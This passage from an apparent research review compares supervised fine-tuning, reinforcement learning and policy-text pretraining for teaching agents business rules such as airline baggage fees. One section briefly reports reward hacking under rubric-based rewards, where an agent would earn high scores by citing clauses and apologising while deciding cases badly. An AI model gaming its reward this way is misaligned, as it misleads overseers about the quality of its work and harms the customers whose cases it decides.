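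*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) links drift to the training objective by tracing forgetting to tokens where the model is confident and the reference contradicts it. Leaving those tokens out of training removed nearly all the forgetting in the paper's tests. This remedy would be risky for teaching a company's policy, because the tokens that contradict a confident model may be where the policy differs from common practice, and the agent most needs to learn those differences.

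Mixing in old data may be safer. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simple mathematical model with one old and one new behaviour. If training uses only new data, the best fit gives the old behaviour a weight of zero, even though the model could represent both. If 10% of the data shows the old behaviour, the best fit gives it a weight of 10%. Real networks are more complicated, but Liu and colleagues saw a consistent result when they mixed questions about the policy into SFT, as the policy agents kept answering such questions.

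### Changes inside the model

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for drift in models' internal activations. They trained two Qwen models on 47,000 maths problems, each once by SFT on a stronger model's reasoning and once by RL on final answers. The larger model's accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after SFT, but only to 76.1% after RL. To compare the models' activations, they trained a separate network to describe them all using one shared list of features, which are recurring patterns of activity. SFT quickly produced many features that the original model hardly used, while RL produced fewer, which kept changing during training.

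The researchers then tested whether some features cause RL's gains on tasks outside maths. From five sets of general questions, they selected those that the RL model got right and the original got wrong. On these questions, 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger were more active after RL in all five sets. When the researchers set these features to zero, the RL models got 14% to 46% of the questions wrong. Setting them to a high value in the original models, without any training, corrected 12.5% to 56% of the wrong answers.

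The selection of questions makes these effects look larger than they are. The RL models start at 100% on the chosen questions and the original models at zero, so almost any disturbance will lower one score and raise the other. An original model that switched to guessing would get about a quarter of four-option questions right. PIQA has two-option questions, which the researchers had not used to find the features. Guessing would get half of them right, but the intervention corrected only 28% and 33%. The best results, such as 56% on one set of science questions, are well above guessing and are better evidence that the features matter.

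The comparison between SFT and RL isn't fully controlled, because SFT used a learning rate 50 times as high as RL's and trained on text from another model. Either difference could produce more new features, whatever the training method. The interventions tested only what RL gained, so they don't show that the features SFT added caused its failures.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found a case that seems to contradict Shenfeld and colleagues. They identified which attention heads (the parts of a model that carry information between positions in a text) mattered for a science task. By the end of training, the RL model had kept 72.5% of the original set of heads and the SFT model 59.0%. The RL model also forgot less, even though its KL divergence from the original model was larger. This result doesn't directly test the earlier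 claim, because the researchers measured the divergence on old tasks rather than on the new one. They also applied RL to a model that had already gone through SFT, and studied only one small model.

Drift explains the loss of old abilities better than it explains a failure to learn a new rule. In Lin and colleagues' games, penalising drift helped less than varying the prompts. Among the results for policy agents, the one that best fits drift is the early and near-total loss of the ability to follow a *different* policy in the prompt.

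## Does reinforcement learning teach rules better than worked examples do?

Reinforcement learning (RL) does not reliably teach rules better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does. RL is good at strengthening a method the model already uses sometimes, and it usually damages the model's other abilities less than SFT does. But RL can't reward a rule the model never tries, and many business rules are so arbitrary that a model would seldom guess them. A few worked examples can show the model such a rule, and RL can then train it to apply the rule reliably. When SFT gets as many examples as RL gets attempts, and the examples come from a suitable source, models trained with either method score about the same on unfamiliar tasks.

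### The case for RL

Results from Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that RL tends to preserve a model's other abilities because it trains on the model's own attempts. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches the same conclusion across several tasks and model families, and finds that penalties for drifting from the original model matter much less than training on the model's own attempts.

RL also rewards any correct solution, while SFT reinforces only the demonstrated one. In the card game, an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king worth 10 can make 24 as either (10 × 3 − 6) × 1 or 10 × 3 − 6 ÷ 1, but SFT on the second formula makes the first less likely.

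Work in several specialised fields adds to Chu and colleagues' evidence for RL. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) reports that RL consistently beat SFT at translating legal texts, and cites a medical study in which RL scored 8 points higher than SFT on questions unlike those in training. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), about filtering images under changing safety policies, argues that models trained with RL should adapt better to a new policy because RL improves instruction-following and preserves what the model learned in pretraining.

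The way RL updates a model also sets its main limit. In GRPO, a widely used form of RL, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right attempts likelier and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The same happens if all eight are right. For a model that succeeds with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both kinds is

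1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸

This is 99% when p is 0.5, 57% when it is 0.1 and only 8% when it is 0.01.

### Abilities that SFT loses and RL restores

In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) repeated the card and navigation experiments of Chu and colleagues, but tested many checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) instead of only the last one. They also trained models to find the rank of a matrix and tested them on determinants. On all three tasks, success under the changed conditions peaked during SFT and then fell. RL recovered part of the loss but seldom raised a model's success above its earlier peak.

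In the card game, the Llama model peaked early, at checkpoint 140 of 1,100. Much of its improvement up to that point came from learning the answer format. At checkpoint 10, 80% of its steps broke the format and it solved no hands with the new card values. By checkpoint 50, format errors had almost disappeared and it solved 12.4% of those hands, rising to 17.5% at the peak. On another task, Qwen peaked later in training, at checkpoint 650 of 800.

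The researchers also started RL from 16 different checkpoints of Qwen-2.5-7B. These are five of them:

| SFT checkpoint | Familiar hands, before RL | New card values, before RL | New card values, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1% | 19.7% | 16.7% |
| 400 | 32.5% | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| 800 | 46.6% | 14.1% | 19.7% |
| 1,200 | 61.1% | 17.5% | 12.0% |
| 1,600 | 67.5% | 12.8% | 9.8% |

The test has 234 hands, so chance alone could move any of these scores by several points. The pattern across all 16 checkpoints is more convincing, because RL raised the score from every checkpoint between 400 and 1,100 and lowered it from every other one. Jin and colleagues explain this by the balance of rewards. If RL starts too early in SFT, the model seldom succeeds, and if it starts too late, the model succeeds too often and varies its answers too little to give RL much to compare.

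Their comparison favours SFT in one respect. They chose the best SFT checkpoint by testing on the new card values, and picking the highest of many noisy scores makes the peak look higher than it is. An airline can't choose a checkpoint this way, because it doesn't know how its baggage rule will change. Loss and accuracy on familiar hands wouldn't help it choose either, since both were still improving when the model began to get worse under the new rule. All these scores are also low. Using other models, Lin and colleagues got 86% under the same change of card values with SFT on demonstrations that included reasoning, so the choice of demonstrations may matter far more than whether RL ends slightly above or below the SFT peak.

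To see whether the pattern held outside games, Jin and colleagues used SFT to train two Qwen models on long mathematical reasoning, then applied RL to maths problems. They averaged the models' scores on six tests of other abilities, including science, instruction-following and safety. The 7-billion-parameter model's average fell from 55.3 to 51.1 after SFT and returned to 54.6 after RL. The 3-billion-parameter model's average fell from 46.4 to 42.0, then rose to 43.6. They label the first score in each series as the best SFT checkpoint, but it is identical to the original model's score. The experiment supports the claim that RL repairs some of the damage, but gives no evidence of an early improvement from SFT.

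RL can also do damage when it starts from a model that has had no SFT. After 400 steps of RL, the original 7-billion-parameter model's safety score dropped from 74.5 to 6.5, and its score on four-option science questions dropped from 33.9 to 15.2. The science score is worse than guessing, so the model may have stopped giving answers in the expected form. This was a single run, but it suggests that training an agent only on whether its fees are correct could make it less likely to refuse requests it should refuse.

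### Giving SFT as much data as RL

Comparisons of RL and SFT often give RL more data. RL might make eight attempts at each problem, while SFT gets one solution. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues matched the amounts in several ways. If RL attempted a problem eight times and got it right three times, matching by problem gives SFT one correct solution, and matching by correct attempts gives it three. Matching by total attempts gives it all eight, and SFT trains the model to reproduce them all, including the five with wrong answers.

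The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 maths problems and averaged its scores on 12 tests of other kinds of reasoning, such as planning and science. The solutions for supervised fine-tuning came either from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or from the copy of Qwen2.5-7B that they had already trained with reinforcement learning.

| Training | Solutions for SFT | Average on other reasoning |
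|---|---|---|
| None | | 33.8 |
| RL | | 43.8 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions, one per problem | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT on the RL model's solutions, one per problem | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT on a mix, 70% from the RL model, one per problem | About 15,000 | 40.1 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions, total attempts matched | 138,264 | 36.7 |
| SFT on the RL model's solutions, total attempts matched | 138,264 | 43.7 |
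| SFT on a mix, 90% from the RL model, total attempts matched | About 138,000 | 44.4 |

Hou and colleagues first matched SFT to RL by the number of correct attempts, which gave SFT 39,623 solutions and brought it to slightly below RL. When they matched total attempts instead, SFT caught up. The best SFT mix beat RL by only 0.6 points, about what chance variation in the test questions would produce, and they trained each model only once. The result was the same with a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, where RL scored 42.5 and the best SFT mix scored 42.6.

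The solutions with wrong answers did no visible harm. Replacing about 10,000 of them with new correct ones changed the average from 43.7 to 43.4. The researchers think this is because most of the steps in those solutions were right, and a check of a sample by another model supported this. Training on a smaller set of solutions, repeated for about the same number of updates, worked less well than training on the whole set, so the gain came from the variety of solutions and not just from longer training.

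The source of the solutions mattered at least as much as their number. With Qwen3-14B's solutions, a nearly ninefold increase in data raised the average by only 1.8 points. With both models, SFT matched RL only when at least half of its data came from the RL model, which required running RL first. The result shows that SFT can teach a model what another model learned through RL, which is evidence against a basic defect in SFT's objective. But it doesn't show that a company could skip RL and get the same model by training on another model's demonstrations.

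Two of the 12 tests also distort the averages. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it, two sets of hard multiple-choice questions, account for about three quarters of the gap between RL and SFT that uses one of the RL model's solutions per problem. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, so random guessing would score roughly 10%, but the model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1%. Most of its answers therefore probably failed because of format or length rather than reasoning. Without these two tests, the 70% mix with one solution per problem averages 44.5 and RL averages 44.7, so SFT may have needed much less extra data to match RL's reasoning than the headline comparison suggests.

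Hou and colleagues think larger datasets help because they contain more of the rarely used solution methods. They had a language model label the methods in each solution, and it found 138, from the pigeonhole principle to Vieta's formulas. One solution per problem from the RL model covered 101 of these methods, and eight per problem covered 132. To test their explanation, they trained a model on data that left out solutions using the rarer methods. On MMLU-Pro, that model used rare methods in 455 answers and got 40 of them right, while the model trained on the full range used them in 550 answers and got 108 right.

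Training on rare methods makes a model use them more, but the effect on its score looks small. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so if the researchers used all of them, 68 more correct answers would add about half a percentage point. In a baggage policy, the closest equivalent of a rare method is a rare branch of a rule. An agent that never sees that branch in training can't fall back on general knowledge the way a model can in mathematics.

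The researchers also prove, for a very small neural network, that RL learns all the correct answers to a problem about equally, while SFT reliably learns only those common enough in its data. Their proof assumes that pretraining has already linked every clue in a problem to the right answer, so RL never has to discover a rule the network lacks.

### Rules that the model never tries

Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models*, tested what happens without that assumption. They collected 72 cases from atmospheric science and related fields in which a familiar formula stops working when conditions change. Carbon dioxide's warming effect is one. For small increases it is roughly proportional to the increase, but for large ones it follows

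5.35 × ln(C / C₀)

in watts per square metre, where C₀ is the starting concentration and C the new one. For a doubling from 280 parts per million, this gives 3.71, while extending the straight line gives 5.35.

Before any training, open models in 16 configurations scored 13 to 57 points lower on problems where the familiar formula doesn't work than on matching problems where it works. Between 32% and 69% of the wrong answers were within 2% of the value the familiar formula gives, so the models often kept using it, much as the game models kept using old card values. Warning the models that the formula didn't apply recovered at most 8.4 points, while giving them the right formula closed most of the gap.

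The researchers then used RL to train models to solve such problems without the formula in the prompt. Training on 190 atmospheric problems improved Qwen3-8B by 24 points on new problems of the same kind and by 19 on problems from other fields such as hydrology, so the benefits of RL spread beyond the training problems. But they did not extend to formulas that the model never produced. In a further experiment, Qwen3-8B had given no correct answer in 1,280 attempts before training for 14 of the cases, and RL alone did not teach it 13 of them in any run. It learned all ten cases in which more than 10% of its attempts before training were correct. Another 200 steps of RL on eight unlearned cases taught the model none of them. In seven of these, about 8,500 further attempts each earned no reward, so RL had nothing to strengthen.

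To test whether demonstrations could help, Ran and colleagues took 17 cases that Qwen3-8B had rarely solved and that RL had failed to teach it. They gave the original model the right formula, had it write a short program for each problem, and checked that the program worked. Then they removed the formula from the prompt. They randomly assigned each case zero, one, two or four of the resulting examples, trained the model on them by SFT, and applied the same RL to every case. They did this twice, with a new random assignment each time.

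Worked examples raised final accuracy on the difficult problems by 61.3 percentage points (95% interval 38.5 to 82.9). The model learned 16 of the 26 cases with examples and none of the 8 without. With one example, accuracy was 3.3% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 55.0% after reinforcement learning (RL). With four examples, it rose from 50.6% to 87.5%. SFT led the model to produce the right formula in some attempts, which RL could then reward.

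Cases were randomly assigned to get examples, so differences in difficulty can't easily explain the result. But the number of cases is small, and a repeat with another model, Ministral 3 8B, didn't meet the success criterion the researchers had set in advance. The repeat showed a gain of 50.0 points, but with only three control cases, the interval ran from −20.0 to 94.4. The test problems also reused the training problems' templates with different numbers. On separately written problems, models with worked examples scored 19.0% and those without scored 15.2%, a difference too small to show that the formulas transferred to these problems.

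The content of the example mattered. When the researchers stated the formula in one sentence instead of giving it as a program, it brought no clear benefit, and the models never repeated the sentence when asked for it. The researchers also trained the model on its own attempts, with guidance on each token from a copy of the model that could see the formula. This raised accuracy from zero to 70.7% on seven cases the model had never solved unaided.

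Airline rules also vary in how easily a model can guess them. A model that has to guess a silver member's baggage allowance will sometimes try two bags, so RL that rewards correct fees could teach it that number. It would almost never guess a rule like "the third global value times 8", from the artificial policies of Liu and colleagues, so it would need demonstrations or the policy text before RL could teach it that rule.

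### Teaching when a rule applies

Examples do not have to be complete solutions. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, kept the SFT objective but changed what the model imitates. Their method, Theorem-SFT, describes each theorem in three parts:

- the conditions under which it holds, with counterexamples
- which objects in a problem play which roles in the theorem
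- how to draw the conclusion

For Pythagoras' theorem, the condition is a right angle, and the roles include the side opposite that angle. The researchers had noticed that models tended to apply the theorem whenever the words "right angle" appeared, even if the relevant angle was not 90 degrees. Other training texts show how to chain several theorems together. All the training texts come from the same problems and solutions that ordinary SFT used.

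| Model and test | Original | Ordinary SFT | Theorem-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, competition maths | 30.6% | 23.4% | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, competition maths | 40.4% | 35.6% | 45.2% |
| Mistral-7B, competition maths | 40.6% | 44.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, geometry with diagrams | 49.5% | 38.8% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, geometry with diagrams | 36.0% | 34.6% | 35.5% |

Theorem-SFT did not win everywhere. On another maths test, the smaller Llama model scored 45.4% after ordinary SFT and 42.4% after Theorem-SFT.

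Some of Theorem-SFT's advantage may come from not training on solutions to particular problems, which may leave the model's own way of working through problems intact. Ordinary SFT made both Llama models worse, and the printed answers from a model trained this way are much terser than the original model's. Peng and colleagues did not compare Theorem-SFT with RL or with SFT on longer solutions.

Correct answers also don't prove that the model applied the theorems properly. In one of the printed successes, a triangle has AB equal to BC, so the angles at A and C must be equal. The trained model made the kind of mistake the method should prevent, writing that the angles at A and B were equal, but still reached the right answer of 28 degrees.

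For an airline, this approach would mean training on the conditions of the baggage rule, including bookings the rule does not apply to. That might help with the rule's rare branches, but no one has tested the approach on a policy document.

### What each comparison keeps equal

These results conflict less than the titles of the papers suggest, because the researchers compared different things.

| Comparison | What differs | What is equal | What remains uneven |
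|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | SFT or RL | Starting model, computation | Source and variety of the responses |
| Jin and colleagues | The point at which SFT gives way to RL | Original model, task | Total training |
| Hou and colleagues | SFT or RL | Problems, number of attempts, cost of the updates | The best SFT data needs an earlier RL run |
| Ran and colleagues | Number of worked examples before RL | RL procedure, with cases assigned at random | Few cases |
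| Peng and colleagues | Solutions or descriptions of theorems | SFT objective, source problems | Form and content of the training text |

Hou and colleagues come closest to testing the training objective alone, and they find little difference between SFT and RL. Ran and colleagues have the clearest causal design, but they test whether RL needs demonstrations, not which method is better. In both studies, the content of the training data has a large effect on the result. Chu and colleagues found a real difference for the data they used, but it is weak evidence about SFT on better data.

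### Policies that need judgement

A program can check the answer in nearly all these experiments. A program can also check a baggage fee, but not a decision to waive the fee in "exceptional circumstances", because someone has to decide whether that rule applies.

Ran and colleagues measured a simple form of this judgement by asking models whether the familiar formula was valid. The score was the share of invalid cases that the model called invalid, minus the share of valid cases that it called invalid. On the cases that the models learned through RL on correct answers, this score fell by 9.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 15.2 for Qwen3.5-9B, even as their calculations improved. A model may not need this judgement to answer correctly. For example, the logarithmic formula for carbon dioxide also works for small increases, so a model could always use it without knowing where the simpler formula fails.

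When no program can check the answer, developers often have a language model score each response against a rubric, or list of criteria. RL can then raise the score without improving the response. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case in which judges given the rubric preferred the RL-trained model, while judges without it preferred the original model. The gains were mostly on criteria that check whether something is present, such as completeness. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also reports that training scores diverged from an independent measure of quality. An airline agent trained on such a reward could learn to mention hardship, cite the clause and apologise in every reply while deciding the cases badly.

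RL can teach judgement when the reward covers it. In another version of their training, Ran and colleagues also rewarded correct statements about whether the formula applied. On cases outside the training set, this raised the judgement score by 25.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 54.9 for Qwen3.5-9B compared with rewarding answers alone. But the researchers knew in advance where each formula stops working. To reward correct judgements about "exceptional circumstances", people at the airline would first have to agree on the right decision in every training case. They would need the same agreement to write good demonstrations.

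## Does training on the text of the policy help?

Training on the policy's text helps with ordinary tasks. The text states rules that a model would otherwise have to infer from demonstrations. Agents trained on text about the policy before SFT complete more tasks than agents trained on demonstrations alone, especially when demonstrations are few. But much of this text consists of more worked cases. In Liu and colleagues' main comparison, the stronger of their two models did no better after this training than it had with the policy in its prompt.

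### Turning a policy into training text

The method that Liu and colleagues propose is Category-Aware Policy Continued Pretraining, or CAP-CPT. It begins with a language model that splits the policy into separate statements and sorts them into four types. The researchers used the model they were about to train, so that no knowledge leaked in from a stronger one. The types are:

- factual, such as how many days a refund takes
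- behavioural, such as the duty to list the details of a change and get a "yes" from the customer before making it
- simple conditional, such as the rule that an agent can't cancel a trip after the customer has flown part of it
- complex conditional, with nested branches, such as the baggage rule

The model then writes different training text for each type of statement. It writes paraphrases and questions with answers for every statement. For each behavioural rule, it also writes about 1,000 situations, each with a response that follows the rule. For the duty to confirm changes, a response could describe an extra bag and its price and ask whether to go ahead. For conditional rules, the model writes simulated scenarios, small problems that each depend on a single rule. It draws customers and bookings from the database and works out the answer. All this text refers to the policy by its code.

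The baggage rule could produce these items:

| Kind of text | Training item |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Under policy #P12301, silver members in economy check two bags per passenger free and pay $50 for each further bag. |
| Question and answer | How many free bags does policy #P12301 give a gold member in basic economy? Two per passenger. |
| Simulated scenario | A gold member books business seats for two passengers with eight bags. The allowance is three each, or six in all, so two bags are extra and the fee is $100. |
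| Demonstration | A silver member flying alone in economy wants a second bag. The agent looks up the customer and the booking, reasons that both bags are free, and enters two bags with none paid. |

Next, the researchers mix this text with the demonstrations and continue pretraining the model on the mixture. Unlike in SFT, the loss covers every token, including those in the questions. They then run ordinary SFT on the same demonstrations.

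The amounts are very uneven. A policy yields fewer than 1,000 questions and answers but 5,000 scenarios for each conditional rule. With five tasks and five numbers to compute in each, that makes up to

5 × 5 × 5,000 = 125,000 scenarios

An agent listed as having 1,000 demonstrations may have practised on more than 100,000 smaller problems. These problems are easy to produce because nobody has to record a complete conversation, but they mean that the comparison with SFT alone does not hold the amount of training constant.

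### Gains on the artificial policies

The table gives the share of requests completed after CAP-CPT and SFT, on policies with five tasks, and in brackets the gain over SFT alone:

| Model and workflow depth | 1,000 demonstrations | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B, depth 1 | 0.57 (+0.53) | 0.94 (+0.14) | 0.98 (+0.03) | 0.98 (+0.01) | 0.99 (+0.01) |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, depth 2 | 0.43 (+0.40) | 0.66 (+0.43) | 0.74 (+0.43) | 0.88 (+0.41) | 0.90 (+0.31) |
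| Qwen-2.5-32B, depth 3 | 0.36 (+0.36) | 0.63 (+0.49) | 0.72 (+0.46) | 0.85 (+0.53) | 0.85 (+0.33) |
| Qwen-3-32B, depth 1 | 0.44 (+0.41) | 0.67 (+0.26) | 0.72 (+0.17) | 0.74 (+0.03) | 0.80 (+0.02) |
| Qwen-3-32B, depth 2 | 0.27 (+0.25) | 0.35 (+0.17) | 0.46 (+0.23) | 0.53 (+0.18) | 0.57 (+0.15) |
| Qwen-3-32B, depth 3 | 0.16 (+0.15) | 0.27 (+0.14) | 0.39 (+0.22) | 0.41 (+0.10) | 0.47 (+0.11) |

On the hardest policies, adding training on the policy text raised Qwen-2.5-32B's score from 0.00 to 0.36 with 1,000 demonstrations and from 0.52 to 0.85 with 30,000. At depth one, the gain almost disappeared as demonstrations increased, because supervised fine-tuning alone already reached 0.98.

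Qwen-3-32B improved less. Liu and colleagues write that their method adds over 10% in every setting for this model, but their table shows gains of only two and three points at depth one. Even with 30,000 demonstrations, the model scored 0.80, 0.57 and 0.47 at the three depths, compared with 0.82, 0.62 and 0.53 when it had the policy in its prompt. Changing the number of tasks at depth one made little difference. The trained model scored 0.86 against 0.83 with three tasks, and the scores were within a point of each other with eight or twelve. For a company using this model, the benefit of internalisation would be an input up to 97.3% shorter, rather than better answers.

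At depth three, the trained Qwen-2.5-32B scored 0.85 with no policy in its prompt, while Qwen-3-32B, the stronger model, scored 0.53 with the full policy text in its prompt. The weaker model also scored higher with SFT alone.

One model can also learn several policies. When the researchers trained Qwen-3-32B on four policies together, each with its own code, its scores stayed within three points of those from separate training. All four had a workflow depth of one, so this was an easy test of whether rules interfere with each other.

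### Which part of the training does the work

To find out what each part of CAP-CPT contributes, Liu and colleagues trained variants of Qwen-3-32B on the policy with five tasks at depth three. In the last two rows, the demonstrations include reasoning that the model wrote itself.

| Training | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
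| CAP-CPT, then SFT | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| The same without simulated scenarios | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| All text and demonstrations in one round of SFT | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| SFT alone, own reasoning | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| CAP-CPT, then SFT, own reasoning | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

Leaving out the simulated scenarios removed between 27% and 50% of the gain over SFT alone, depending on the number of demonstrations. That is surprisingly little, since the scenarios are by far the largest part of the data. However, the researchers say in one place that they left the scenarios out and in another that they removed portions of them. If some stayed in, these numbers understate how much the scenarios matter.

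These agents also saw the demonstrations twice, so the rest of the gain may not be due only to the paraphrases and questions. Liu and colleagues do not report a run with continued pretraining on the demonstrations alone, which would show how much the extra exposure contributed.

They take the single-round variant as evidence that the pretraining loss helps, since the same material helped less under SFT. But that variant changed the order of training as well as the loss. The two-stage version ended with training on task demonstrations alone, which could by itself make its agents a few points better at tasks.

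With plenty of demonstrations, using the model's own reasoning helped about as much as CAP-CPT. With 30,000 demonstrations, adding CAP-CPT to that reasoning raised the score from 0.46 to 0.58. This was the only version at this level of difficulty in which Qwen-3-32B beat the score it got with the policy in the prompt, and the five-point margin came from a single run.

*New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) separates the kinds of text more cleanly, using 75 invented news items with five questions each. One item defines a new operation, "addiplication", as (x + y) · y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. A model couldn't guess this definition, just as it couldn't guess an arbitrary business rule. Qwen 2.5 models with at least 3 billion parameters usually answered such questions well when the item was in the prompt, but poorly after fine-tuning on the item alone.

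The researchers then had each model read an item and write more training text about it. For the model with 14 billion parameters, paraphrases helped little. Text that explained the item's consequences helped much more, and questions with answers helped most. On mathematics and coding, the questions and answers brought the larger models close to the scores they got with the item in the prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports a similar benefit from adding inferences that a model has drawn from the training material. It cites models that were fine-tuned on "B's mother is A" but can't say who A's son is.

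So rewording the baggage rule a hundred times would probably help little, because the text has to make the model use the rule. That makes it harder to separate text from cases, since a question about the addiplication of two particular numbers is also a worked case.

Where the text appears matters too. When Park and colleagues put the news item at the start of each training conversation, before the question and answer, the models learned almost nothing from the questions. They call this effect contextual shadowing, and suggest that it happens because a model with the item in its context already gives the answer a high probability, so training on the answer changes the model little. This is a good reason to put a code, rather than the policy itself, before each demonstration.

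### The retail test

On the retail section of *τ-bench*, CAP-CPT followed by SFT completed 28.70% of tasks, which corresponds to 33 successes. There were 31 successes with the policy in the prompt and 27 after SFT alone. Two extra tasks are no evidence that the method beats prompting, and six are weak evidence that it beats SFT alone. The clearer benefit is that the input became 34.8% shorter without a visible loss in performance.

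Qwen-3-32B sorted these policies without human correction. Measured against the researchers' hand-assigned labels, it identified the complex conditional rules perfectly, though each document contains only one or two. It found only 60% of the factual statements and 55% of the behavioural ones. Statements missed at this stage get no paraphrases, questions or role-model responses, so a company using CAP-CPT would benefit from checking the model's sorting before training.

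### Adding reinforcement learning

CAP-CPT has no RL stage. TriMPI, a method Wang and colleagues published in October 2025, adds one and applies to policies that involve images. The two studies share several researchers.

In ClevrPolicy, one of the paper's two benchmarks, the policy is a tree of yes-or-no questions about a computer-generated picture of simple objects. In one tree, a picture with a cyan object that is small, cylindrical and made of rubber leads to the answer "Case 0". The hardest trees have six levels and 55 possible answers. One version states every condition in words, and another shows some of them as small pictures. The models trained on ten named policies at once, with 2,000 pictures for each.

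GTAPolicy is closer to a business setting. Its 24 rules determine which version of a tool an agent must call, based on customer details such as age, account type and credit. It has only 451 training cases and 106 test cases.

TriMPI has three stages:

1. Continued pretraining on sequences that contain the policy, the pictures, a question, the reasoning and the answer. The loss covers all the text but skips the pictures.
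2. SFT on the same reasoning and answers, with the policy removed from the prompt.
3. RL, again without the policy in the prompt, but with an addition called PolicyRollout.

PolicyRollout addresses the main weakness of RL, which is that it can't strengthen a rule the model never tries. For each question, the model makes some attempts without the policy and the same number with the policy in its prompt. Training compares the rewards of all the attempts, then updates the model as if it had made them all without the policy.

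If eight attempts without the policy all fail, the model would learn nothing from them alone. Suppose eight more attempts include the policy and two of them succeed. The mean reward over all sixteen is then 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Each success has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has an advantage of −0.38, so training makes the successful reasoning more likely even when the policy is absent.

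These are the scores of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes text and images, on the six-level trees and on the tool policy. GRPO is the form of RL described earlier, and DAPO is a variant that doesn't penalize moving away from the original model.

| Training | Trees in words | Trees with pictures | Tool policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, policy in prompt | 13.2% | 5.7% | 21.5% |
| SFT with reasoning | 17.8% | 14.3% | 54.5% |
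| Policy text, SFT | 22.8% | 27.1% | 65.5% |
| SFT, GRPO | 47.1% | 64.5% | 72.2% |
| Policy text, SFT, GRPO | 55.9% | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| Policy text, SFT, GRPO with PolicyRollout | 65.9% | 84.7% | 81.1% |
| SFT, DAPO | 67.6% | 74.4% | 72.4% |
| Policy text, SFT, DAPO | 65.9% | 81.5% | 75.1% |
| Policy text, SFT, DAPO with PolicyRollout | 77.8% | 85.0% | 76.0% |

RL made the largest difference. On the trees, it also had more training data than SFT (20,000 questions against about 2,500 reasoning examples), but that explains only part of its lead. When Wang and colleagues restricted GRPO to the questions from the SFT examples, the model still scored 34.1% on trees in words and 54.0% on trees with pictures. When they instead continued SFT on the 20,000 answers, without reasoning, it scored 22.3% and 14.2%.

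Without DAPO, the policy text added between 5 and 16 points in every comparison, with or without GRPO afterward. With DAPO, its effect ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 7. Most of the benefit remained after RL, although later training can erase what a model learns from text. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, stories about AI behaviour had little effect on realistic tests after reasoning training.

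PolicyRollout added 10 to 12 points on trees in words, about 4 on trees with pictures, and less than 2 on the tool policy. With 106 test cases, the gain on the tool policy could easily be chance.

Unlike Qwen-3-32B under CAP-CPT, this model ended far above the score it got with the policy in its prompt, though it had started very low. Claude-4-Sonnet, a much stronger model, scored 90.1%, 77.8% and 56.0% with the policies in its prompt, and the small trained model beat two of those three scores.

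The extra stages also limited the damage to other abilities. After SFT on the tool policy, accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 31.7% to 10.4%, about the same as guessing, while the model trained with TriMPI and GRPO scored 35.8%. Accuracy at recognising harmful responses still fell with TriMPI, from 87.2% before training to an average of 76.1%, compared with 68.1% after SFT.

### New policies in the prompt

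Wang and colleagues also tested policy override. On the tool policy, the prompt changed some of the rules, such as by tying the choice of text-recognition tool to new credit limits. On ClevrPolicy, the prompt replaced the whole tree but kept its name, which makes the test closer to policy substitution.

TriMPI with GRPO scored 48.7% on new trees in words and 82.7% on new trees with pictures. SFT followed by GRPO, without the policy text or PolicyRollout, scored 30.8% and 34.0%, and the untrained model scored 13.2% and 6.6%. On the changed tool rules, TriMPI scored 63.0%, compared with 46.3% without the policy text or PolicyRollout.

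These results are much better than the near-zero substitution scores of Liu and colleagues' agents. One likely reason is that TriMPI's pretraining sequences contain a full policy followed by reasoning about it, so the model practises working from a written policy. CAP-CPT replaces the policy with a code. Training on ten different trees may also have taught the model to follow such trees in general. Wang and colleagues don't report override scores for the policy text and PolicyRollout separately, so it isn't clear which helped.

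The model still used a written policy unreliably. When the researchers put the original policy back into the prompt, the GRPO version's score fell from 65.9% to 35.2% on trees in words and from 84.7% to 69.9% on trees with pictures. On trees in words, it did worse with the policy it had trained on than with an unfamiliar one. The researchers introduced the policy differently in the two tests, so the wording around it may affect the score as much as the rules in it.

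### Rules or better-chosen cases

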